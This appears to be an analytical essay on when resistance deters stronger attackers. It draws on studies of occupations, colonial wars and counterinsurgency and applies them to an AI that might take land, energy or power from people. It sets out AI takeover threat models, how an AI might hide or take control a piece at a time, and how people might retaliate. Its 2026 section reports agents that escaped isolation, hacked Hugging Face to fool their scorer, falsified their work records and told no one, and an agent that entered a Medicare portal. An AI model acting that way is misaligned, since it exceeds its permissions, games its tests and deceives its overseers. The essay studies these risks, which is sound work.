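The political scientist Patricia Sullivan separates war aims that a strong state can achieve by brute force, such as seizing territory, from aims that require the target to comply, such as changing its policies. Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* summarises her 2008 study of military interventions by major powers. Interventions with brute-force aims lasted 15 months on average, and 75 percent succeeded. Those that depended on compliance averaged 36 months, and fewer than half achieved their main political aim. That is about 20 months of war per success for brute-force aims, and more than 72 months for aims that depended on compliance.

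Sullivan and Michael Koch found an even wider difference when they compared the results of 126 wars fought by great powers since the Second World War with the powers' original aims. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* reports that overthrowing a government or defending an ally worked almost every time, but fewer than a third of attempts to impose a political outcome succeeded.

A single war can include both kinds of aim. In Iraq, American forces removed Saddam Hussein's government within weeks, then spent years trying to get Iraqis to accept a new one. The aims also differ in ways besides their need for compliance. For example, a great power defending an ally usually has local people on its side, which would make success more likely anyway.

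Sullivan's work gives little reason to hope that resistance will deter an attack. She found that strong states are most at risk of entering long, expensive and unsuccessful wars when they are unsure how much they will have to spend and lose to achieve their aims. This is especially hard to predict in a war for compliance, because it depends on how much the other side is willing to suffer. Resistance therefore seems to work best in the wars where an attacker is least able to foresee its losses. When force alone is enough, the attacker can predict its losses better but has less to fear from resistance.

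### When conquest pays

A conqueror's need for people's cooperation does not protect them if the conqueror can force them to cooperate. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) examined the German occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies profitably by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate.

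An occupier can take control of the few offices and railway lines that supply an industrial society's workers with wages, coal and food. This makes it harder for skilled workers to refuse to work, even though a modern economy relies on them. From 1940 Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for its own occupation, far more than the occupying troops cost. In mid-1942 Germany had fewer than 3,000 police in the occupied zone and left much of the policing to the French.

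The Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, shows how much withholding labour can hurt the people who do it. French and Belgian troops occupied it in January 1923 to collect reparations, and miners and railway workers refused to cooperate. The German government printed money to support them, which helped destroy the currency, and the government called off the resistance that September. The occupiers left in 1925, after British and American pressure produced a new plan for reparations.

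Alex Danchev, a professor of international relations, was sceptical of Liberman's claim and asked in *Vassals can be good for you* whether conquest pays in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. None of these was a rich industrial society, and Liberman's claim does not cover poor ones. A more serious difficulty is that Germany's wartime occupations ended after a few years, so nobody knows how long the profits would have lasted. Japan held Taiwan for 50 years and Korea for 35, but neither was an industrial society when Japan took it over.

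The Soviet record in Eastern Europe suggests that a long occupation can become less profitable. The Soviet Union stripped factories there after 1945, but by the 1970s it was selling its allies oil below the world price. After Poles rioted over food price increases in 1970, it lent the Polish government money to help reverse the increases. Poles did not win their freedom, but the prospect of more unrest got them better terms, partly because Moscow wanted Poland to stay quiet and productive.

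Sullivan and Liberman disagree less than they seem to. An occupier can make a miner dig coal by controlling his rations, and can check how much he has dug. But it is much harder to make a country govern itself the way the occupier wants after the troops have left.

### Wars for land

Settlers who brought their own workers, or who needed only a few, often wanted the land without its inhabitants, as in the earlier examples of Tasmania and California. Researchers know less about such wars than about others. *Civilized Barbarism* points out that most studies of harm to civilians cover wars between states or civil wars, although colonial wars were very bloody. The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* concludes that before the 1990s, mass atrocities mostly ended after the perpetrators had used overwhelming force and generally succeeded.

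German South West Africa, now Namibia, is a useful case because German officials argued in writing about whether to let the inhabitants live. Settlers wanted the Herero people's grazing land and cattle. In January 1904 the Herero rebelled, killed more than 100 Germans and at first did well against a small garrison. Germany sent thousands of soldiers under General Lothar von Trotha. He defeated the main Herero force at the Waterberg plateau that August, drove the survivors into the desert and had his men guard the waterholes. In October he declared that his troops would shoot every Herero man found inside German territory and drive out the women and children, many of whom died of thirst.

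Theodor Leutwein, the governor, had objected that the colony needed the Herero as herders and labourers. In November the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, urged the Kaiser to withdraw Trotha's order, arguing that it was un-Christian, impossible to carry out, bad for the colony's economy and damaging to Germany's reputation. The chief of the general staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, sympathised with Trotha's aim but thought he lacked the means to achieve it. The Kaiser gave way in December. The army then held the surviving Herero in camps and used them as forced labour, and nearly half the prisoners died.

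The Nama in the south had also taken up arms by then, and some fought as guerrillas for about three years. Germany had around 14,000 soldiers in the colony at the peak. The war cost it nearly 600 million marks, far more than the colony earned, and well over 1,000 German soldiers died, many from disease. In December 1906 the German parliament refused to approve more money for the war. Bülow called an election and made the war its main issue, and the parties that supported him won. The Social Democrats, who had opposed the war, lost nearly half their seats.

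By common estimates, about 60,000 of 80,000 Herero and 10,000 of 20,000 Nama died, although nobody had counted either people before the war. Germany confiscated almost all their land. Their resistance made the conquest very expensive but did not win them better terms. Mack's theory would predict political trouble in Germany, and there was some, but it strengthened the government.

The army's treatment of its prisoners fits the explanation that the need for labour saved the survivors. The case does not show that this was the reason, since Bülow gave several, including that extermination was not feasible. Some Herero were kept alive because they were useful, but their usefulness gave them no power.

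Resistance did sometimes hold settlers back. The Lakota and their allies fought the US Army from 1866 to 1868 and made it abandon three forts, and the treaty that followed recognised their right to the Black Hills. That defeat did not deter the United States from fighting again after an army expedition found gold in the hills in 1874. The Lakota and Cheyenne killed more than 260 soldiers and scouts at the Little Bighorn in 1876, but the United States took the hills the next year.

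The Mapuche of southern Chile did better, keeping most of their land out of Spanish hands for more than two centuries. Independent Chile conquered them between 1861 and 1883, using repeating rifles, railways and the telegraph. Chileans also wanted the land more by then, because they could export wheat grown there, so the wider gap in technology may not have been the only cause. In both cases, resistance protected people until the attacker had more to gain or conquest became easier.

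### Whether brutality works

Armies have often used violence against civilians to defeat guerrillas hiding among them. Arreguín-Toft's theory predicts that this will work militarily, but leaders are not always willing to go that far. He cites Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, who concluded in 1967 that reaching North Vietnam's breaking point, if it had one, would have meant something close to genocide.

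*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 to find out why some led to mass killing. It found that governments fighting major guerrilla insurgencies often use mass killing as a deliberate strategy to cut the guerrillas off from civilian support. Mass killing was more likely when the guerrillas had strong popular support or seriously threatened the government. The features that make a resistance movement dangerous to its enemy therefore also make the enemy more likely to attack the whole population. The study does not show whether killing civilians helps governments win.

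Many scholars think collective violence against civilians provokes more attacks, and one review lists about 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which it did. Such violence makes it unsafe to stay neutral and can create a desire for revenge. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, objects that this evidence is misleading because it records the people who took up arms and leaves out those who were frightened into staying at home. His example is Liakhovo, a Russian village that German troops destroyed in the Second World War. The number of partisan bands in the region then rose from 39 to 74. The historian Alexander Hill found that existing bands had split in half because large groups had become too dangerous, so the rise does not show a wave of recruits.

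#### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall looked for nearly random violence so that he could compare villages that suffered it with similar ones that did not. He found it in Chechnya, where Russian artillery fired on populated places from two bases between 2000 and 2005. The base at Shali, which did 71 percent of the shelling, fired at random times under a standard army procedure meant to keep insurgents from moving. Drunken soldiers or accidents caused most of the shelling from the other base, Khankala.

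He matched 159 strikes with villages that were similar in population, poverty, altitude and recent violence but had not been shelled. He then counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

| Villages | Average attacks in the 90 days before | Average attacks in the 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Similar but not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |
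| Neighbours of shelled villages | 1.55 | 1.43 | −0.12 |
| Neighbours of similar villages | 1.72 | 1.62 | −0.10 |

Insurgent attacks fell by 0.51 more in the shelled villages than in the others, a relative drop of 24 percent. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, so the insurgents do not seem to have moved there. Lyall suggests that villagers blamed the insurgents for drawing fire, or at least saw that the insurgents could not protect anyone.

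He estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks and saved about 71 Russian and allied soldiers. The same strikes killed at least 265 people, nearly four for every soldier saved. An army would consider that a success only if it put a very low value on villagers' lives.

Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about the whole war from 90-day periods. His method can't detect a man who left a shelled village and joined the insurgents elsewhere a year later. He also compared shelling only with no shelling, and trying to win people over might have reduced attacks more. Arreguín-Toft counts eight unequal wars, including those in Malaya and Cyprus, in which concessions such as amnesties or political reforms affected the outcome.

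Another study of Chechnya suggests that the amount of government violence matters. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes how the political scientist Yuri Zhukov analysed 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence there between 2000 and 2012, then checked the pattern against data from 71 other countries. Localities averaged fewer than one rebel attack in months that followed no government violence, though governments presumably use less violence in quiet places. Governments fared worst when they used some repression but not enough, because it angered people without stopping the rebels from fighting back.

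#### The South African War

In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, Downes uses Britain's war against the Boers to argue that indiscriminate violence works best against a small population in a limited area with no outside source of supplies or refuge. The Boers were few, and Britain controlled the sea. British troops burned about 30,000 farmhouses and divided the country with lines of barbed wire and small forts. World History Encyclopedia's *British Concentration Camps in the Boer War* reports that up to 20,000 Black Africans died in the camps, in addition to the Boer deaths described earlier.

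Public anger in Britain had an effect, but it did not stop the war. After the campaigner Emily Hobhouse described the camps in 1901, the government sent a commission to inspect them, and death rates fell sharply over the following months. When the Boers surrendered, Britain gave them £3 million for rebuilding, promised them eventual self-government, and agreed to postpone any decision on votes for Black Africans until they had it. Britain wanted white South Africans to run a loyal and prosperous colony, so it had a reason to be generous to them that Germany did not have with the Herero.

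The Soviet war in Afghanistan also supports Downes, but as a case where extreme violence failed because people had a refuge and a supplier. Around a million Afghans died and more than five million fled abroad, yet the insurgents kept fighting with bases in Pakistan and American weapons.

Brutality can therefore suppress resistance, rather than backfire, when a population is cut off and the army can keep up the violence. A much stronger side is better able to create both conditions.

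### Voters, soldiers and losses

Gil Merom argues in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that democracies lose because part of their own society cannot accept the casualties or the brutality that victory would require. He studied France in Algeria, the United States in Vietnam and Israel in Lebanon. Public opposition was effective in these wars partly because the state relied on its citizens to fight, which Merom calls instrumental dependence.

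All three of his cases are democracies, so they cannot show that autocracies do better. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, compared democracies and autocracies in insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Democracies usually fight insurgents abroad, in wars they chose, while most autocracies fight them at home. After allowing for such differences, Lyall found no link between democracy and either defeat or the length of the war. War on the Rocks reports RAND data in which autocracies won 16 of the 40 insurgencies they fought and lost 12, almost as good a record as democracies had.

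*Democracy Inclusion and Failure Counterinsurgency* reaches a different conclusion by separating democratic procedures, such as competitive elections, from the inclusion of different groups in politics. Neither alone affected a government's chances of suppressing an insurgency, but governments that combined them were much less likely to succeed. The paper's explanation is that inclusive democracies are less willing to be ruthless. Its finding could hold even if Lyall is right about democracies in general, since many of the democracies in his data, especially the older ones, excluded much of their population.

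Losses can still matter despite Lyall's result, because dictators need soldiers too, and soldiers can turn against a war. Portugal was a dictatorship when it fought to keep its African colonies. In 1974, after 13 years of war, its junior officers overthrew the government, and they gave up the colonies within about two years. The army's unwillingness to keep fighting restrained Portugal without any help from voters.

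### A stronger side made of machines

An AI that could run its own power plants and factories would be in a position more like that of the settlers in South West Africa than that of France in Algeria. If it wanted land or energy, it might get them by force alone. It would have no voters to persuade and no junior officers to tire of the war. As long as it still had factories and materials, it could also replace a destroyed machine without recruiting anyone, so it would lose only output.

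At an earlier stage, the AI might still need people to maintain its equipment. That would give people some leverage, but Liberman's evidence suggests that it would be risky to rely on it. Technicians who depended on the AI for food and electricity could find it as hard to refuse to work as French railway workers did under German occupation. They would have more power if their work were hard to check and easy to sabotage.

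Downes's conditions only partly fit an AI attack on humanity. The Boers were a small population in a limited area, but there are more than eight billion people, spread across every continent, and an AI could not easily isolate them all. If all of humanity was under attack, however, it would lack the outside help that some successful insurgencies relied on, because there would be no neighbouring country to offer refuge and no foreign power to send weapons.

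An AI could also have restraints that past conquerors lacked. Developers train AI systems to avoid harming people, and some of that training might last even in a system whose other goals had gone wrong. Moral objections have sometimes mattered in human wars. One of Bülow's reasons for withdrawing the order was that it was incompatible with Christian principles, and armies have refused to shoot protesters. But some soldiers may refuse an order that others obey, whereas copies of one AI would probably all make the same choice, so such a restraint might hold in all of them or in none.

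An AI might also have more to lose than a colonial power did, since it could lose the computers it runs on if it attacked people. That risk should make it more cautious before a war, but could make it keep fighting once a war had started, as governments often do when fighting rebels in their own country.

### When a state no longer needs its citizens

AI could make a government less dependent on its people even if no AI seized power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and coauthors, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Besides voting, people can strike, refuse to enforce the law or rebel. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did most of the policing and administration, a state would lose little when people withdrew their cooperation. It would have less reason to look after them and would be harder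 for them to overthrow. This could happen slowly, without anyone intending it, through many decisions to replace people with cheaper or more capable machines.

Kulveit and coauthors compare this to states that live off oil or other natural resources and so depend less on taxing their people. Political scientists disagree about whether resource wealth makes governments less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exports were linked to authoritarian rule. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic.

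Rulers who do not need their citizens' taxes may still fear revolt. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. The government could have pumped its oil without most of the people who received the money, so the payments look like an attempt to prevent unrest. A government with automated police would have less need to pay. Xu's findings on surveillance and welfare spending in China support this.

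Norway offers a better precedent. It was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969, and its citizens kept control of the money. Institutions that people build while their government needs their support can last after it needs them less. But oil money only made the Norwegian state less dependent on taxpayers. Norwegians still serve as its soldiers, police and officials, and Kulveit and coauthors expect AI to take over those jobs too.

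## What costs people could impose on advanced AI systems

In late 2026, AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. People could therefore hurt an AI by refusing to do this work or by destroying the machines. Mohseni's model counts the losses from refusal and destruction separately. Once an AI no longer needs human workers, people can hurt it only by destroying something it values that they can still reach.

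### What AI systems still need from people

A handful of companies control the production of advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about nine-tenths of the most advanced processors, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the fast memory used with them. One of ASML's machines has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, so an AI that seized ASML's factory would still need most of those suppliers. The few people who control such a chokepoint have a lot of leverage, but they are obvious targets for bribery or force.

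Robots cannot yet take over this work. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, but most of these are stationary arms that repeat a task, and people install and repair them. Humanoid robots might one day do a technician's job, but companies shipped only about 13,000 of them in 2025. An AI would need to replace only those of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers who keep its hardware running. Their number is hard to estimate because the supply chain includes power stations, chemical plants and mines.

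People can refuse to help an AI only if they know they are helping it. Karnofsky imagined AI systems that rent servers through people they have deceived. A technician who replaces a faulty chip usually doesn't know what the computer is running.

### Refusing to work

A refusal to make or replace chips would hurt an AI slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If every such fault ruined a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would fail each year, and an AI without replacements would still have 62 percent of them after five years. It would lose more by missing five years of growth, since the world's stock of AI computing power has been more than doubling every year. But a patient AI might accept that delay if it expected to have everything afterwards.

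Cutting off electricity would work much faster, because many data centres store only enough generator fuel for a day or two. However, an AI that needed a power station could threaten the station's workers, and Liberman's evidence from occupied Europe suggests that many would keep working. A small fraction of the world's technicians, working for high pay or out of fear, might also be enough to run the best data centres.

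People who stop work can offer to start again, so they can still bargain after carrying out their threat. But if they destroy a chip factory, which takes years to rebuild, the AI gains nothing by giving in afterward.

### Fighting an AI that has spread everywhere

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer examined what the United States could do about an AI that had copied itself around the world and threatened humanity. He chose three options the country might be able to use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

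| Option | Purpose | Main doubts about whether it would work | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Disable the electronics and power grids the AI runs on | Buildings shield equipment, and nobody can tell how well without setting off a real pulse | Widespread loss of power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Worldwide internet shutdown | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies | The internet has many spare connections, and a capable AI might find its own routes | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and infrastructure |
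| Specialised AI that takes up the rogue AI's computing power or deletes it | Weaken or remove the AI | The idea is speculative, and the rogue AI might win | Less direct damage, but people might lose control of the new AI too |

By Vermeer's rough estimate, strong electromagnetic pulses over just a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 nuclear explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake these for a first strike and retaliate with nuclear weapons. An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it had reached, and organise that work without the internet.

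Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other options. It could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power wherever it could. But the restrictions that kept the specialised AI under human control might also make it too weak to win. He concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, so it is vital to prevent a crisis, and that governments should plan a joint response before one happens.

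Vermeer's conclusion is about whether people could defeat an AI, not how much they could make it lose. If a pulse destroyed half of an AI's computers and the rest kept working, the attack would fail by his standard, but the AI might lose half its output. The paper therefore doesn't show that people have no deterrent, a question Vermeer deliberately left out. He also left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better wherever people can identify the targets. And he assumed that the AI could survive without human maintainers, which rules out the leverage people now have from refusing to work.

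A greater worry is that an electromagnetic pulse could hurt people more than the AI. Vermeer warns that an AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover, while people would have crippled the power and communications they needed to keep fighting.

### Threats that would hurt people more than the AI

During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, trains stopped, mobile networks failed and many shops could not take card payments, while most data centres kept running on their own generators. Cutting the power would hurt people first, so an AI might reasonably doubt that they would do it deliberately.

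Suppose everything people value adds up to 100 units. They would lose 30 units by ordering a shutdown, which has an even chance of stopping an AI. If the AI is about to take all 100, a shutdown saves 50 on average, which is more than the 30 lost. If the AI is about to take 10, a shutdown saves only 5 on average. People therefore gain from a shutdown only when the AI would otherwise take more than 60.

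The threat is therefore most believable against an AI that is trying to kill everyone and least believable against one that takes a little at a time, an approach Schelling called salami tactics. An AI could gain control of one power company or government department after another without taking enough at once to make a shutdown worthwhile. People would have to treat each small loss as part of a larger one, which is hard when they are unsure what the AI wants.

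In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan use a threat of this kind to deter a Chinese invasion, by threatening to destroy its own chip factories. When an American congressman mentioned the idea in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister said that his forces would not let anyone blow up the island's facilities. China has little reason to fear this threat because Taiwan's government rejects it.

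McKinney and Harris suggested that the destruction could be automatic, so that nobody could back out at the last moment. An automatic shutdown might also make a threat against an AI more believable, but a false alarm could cause a disaster. An AI good at hacking might disable the mechanism, or set it off to make people abandon it.

It would be safer to make a shutdown less harmful to people. If backup systems cut the harm from 30 units to 5, people in the example would gain by responding to any loss above 10. Manual controls for water and power would therefore strengthen deterrence without harming anyone. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy as countries build AI into their economies.

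### Knowing whom to punish

Retaliation also requires people to know who attacked them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, that tested how American officials and analysts would handle this problem. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers in a two-hour meeting.

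In the first half, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals.

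The players' first response depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess might have started a conflict with a country whose help they needed. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting vital infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

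Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, and both were divided over whether civilians should fight. Some players thought people might have to destroy machines that an AI could use. Others replied that the country would need those machines to recover. Past guerrillas mostly attacked the enemy's soldiers and supplies, but people resisting an AI would often be breaking their own machines.

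Many players in RAND's exercise thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far. That opinion is weak evidence, because RAND wrote the spread into the scenario. Nobody played the AI, so the exercise can't show whether a threat would have restrained it. The finding about suspicion is more useful, because retaliation might fall on China if an AI could make its attack look like China's.

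### Why survival is not deterrence

People would be hard to wipe out. In the 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon considered whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that this would be extremely difficult but could not rule it out. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world. Even a catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave about 800,000 alive. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he saw pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI doom.

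The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group in Amsterdam, objected in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once. After taking control, it could proceed as slowly as it liked and order some people to kill others. This is a good objection, because being scattered and adaptable may help people survive a sudden disaster but helps much less against an opponent that keeps searching for survivors.

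Even if RAND's researchers are right that some people would survive, this would deter an AI only if the survivors could do it serious damage and it knew this beforehand. A few hundred thousand people without electricity could do little to a guarded data centre. An AI that wanted land and energy could take both and ignore anyone who stayed out of its way. Aboriginal Tasmanians have many living descendants, but the likelihood that some would survive gave the settlers no reason to stay off their land.

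Dispersal helps deterrence in a more limited way. If millions of people live near power lines and cables, an AI cannot easily find everyone who might cut one. It would have to guard or replace those lines for years, and it could account for that work before it attacked.

### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

AI is getting much better at attacking computers. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed attempt, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. A model first beat the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about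 $50 of computing.

Real defenders would make this harder. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a different test, on real software and hardware, in which the earlier of the two models succeeded on 39 percent of hard challenges but on none in the most difficult category.

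In an open conflict, people could also disconnect machines and use similar models to defend themselves. The institute's test covered breaking into a network, but an AI that relied on what it captured would also have to keep control of the network and maintain the equipment that supports it.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is better evidence of how AI agents behave together. In July OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found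 that many of the agents had impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The agents organised themselves without human instructions. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one was asked to accept "permadeath", while another argued that its sacrifice could save hundreds. Threatening to punish individual copies might have little effect on agents like these, though here they risked only failing a test.

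Barnett doubts that AI systems would unite against people. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can form a group within days, but these agents all came from one company and had the same narrow goal. One agent showed some restraint, refusing to delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of the "huge ethical risks". It still kept using its unauthorised access, and none of the 1,200 agents told a person what was happening.

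The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. The prospect of this penalty led them to look for ways to falsify the records rather than stop cheating, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked.

OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, although they were running on its own computers and it could read their reasoning. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

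People already need AI to find out what other AI systems have done. METR's investigation covered mainly one week of a longer series of events, but the transcripts were so long that its researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

#### The Medicare breach

Australia's government took even longer to learn of a break-in. On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI noticed in mid-August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds that the message went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and that the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

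The known damage was small. OpenAI said the model accessed combined health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to a government server, which investigators were still examining when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) appeared. OpenAI and the government said there was no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

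We can learn little from the breach about how an AI would fight, since the model was doing a routine task. People would also notice an open attack much sooner if it cut off their power or water. The breach is more informative about the time before a conflict, when an AI might be copying itself or gathering resources in secret. About eight weeks of the delay came from slow detection and nearly four from OpenAI's decision to finish investigating before it told anyone. Better monitoring would have shortened only the delay in detection.

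Modest improvements in detection could make secret preparation much riskier. Suppose an AI needs 20 weeks to build a base that people can't reach. If people have a 5 percent chance of noticing the work each week, the AI will finish undetected 36 percent of the time. If the weekly chance is 20 percent, it will finish undetected only about 1 percent of the time.

### Hiding, and what it costs an AI

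People can find a large data centre much more easily than copies of an AI on thousands of private computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models now trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months. The AI Security Institute, which made the estimate, cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the most recent advances.

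An AI would usually have to give something up to hide. The most capable models need many specialised chips with fast connections between them, so copies on ordinary computers would be slower or less capable. The AI would be like guerrillas who are safer in the mountains but cannot run a country from there. Even if people could not destroy such an AI, they might still be able to keep it from achieving most of its goals. That leverage will shrink as developers find ways to run strong models on smaller machines.

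### Divided people who depend on AI

Refusing to help an AI works only if enough people refuse. A country that shuts down its AI systems may fear that a rival will keep its own running and gain a military or economic lead. An AI could encourage that fear by offering one government technology in exchange for electricity and protection. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to work with China against the rogue AI, but they also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis. They wanted a private channel to the Chinese government set up before any such emergency, because trust would be hard to build within a few days.

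Growing dependence on AI also makes a shutdown more harmful. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1 percent of those running Windows, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. A shutdown of AI systems could do far more harm once hospitals, banks and armies rely on them. If the harm from a shutdown in the earlier example rose from 30 units to 50, people would gain nothing by responding even if the AI was about to take everything.

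Keeping some of this leverage takes little effort. Power companies can train staff to run a grid by hand, and governments can agree in advance how to warn each other before they shut anything down. RAND's players also wanted off-switches in robots and other connected machines. Some thought these should be physical, since an AI that controlled a machine might block a command sent through software. Two of the groups worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights, and a hostile government or hacker could misuse them.

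Keeping people in the supply chain for chips and power will be harder. A company that replaces its technicians with robots saves money immediately, but it gives up leverage that protected everyone. No company has much reason to pay for that protection alone, so it will probably disappear as robots improve unless governments require companies to keep it.
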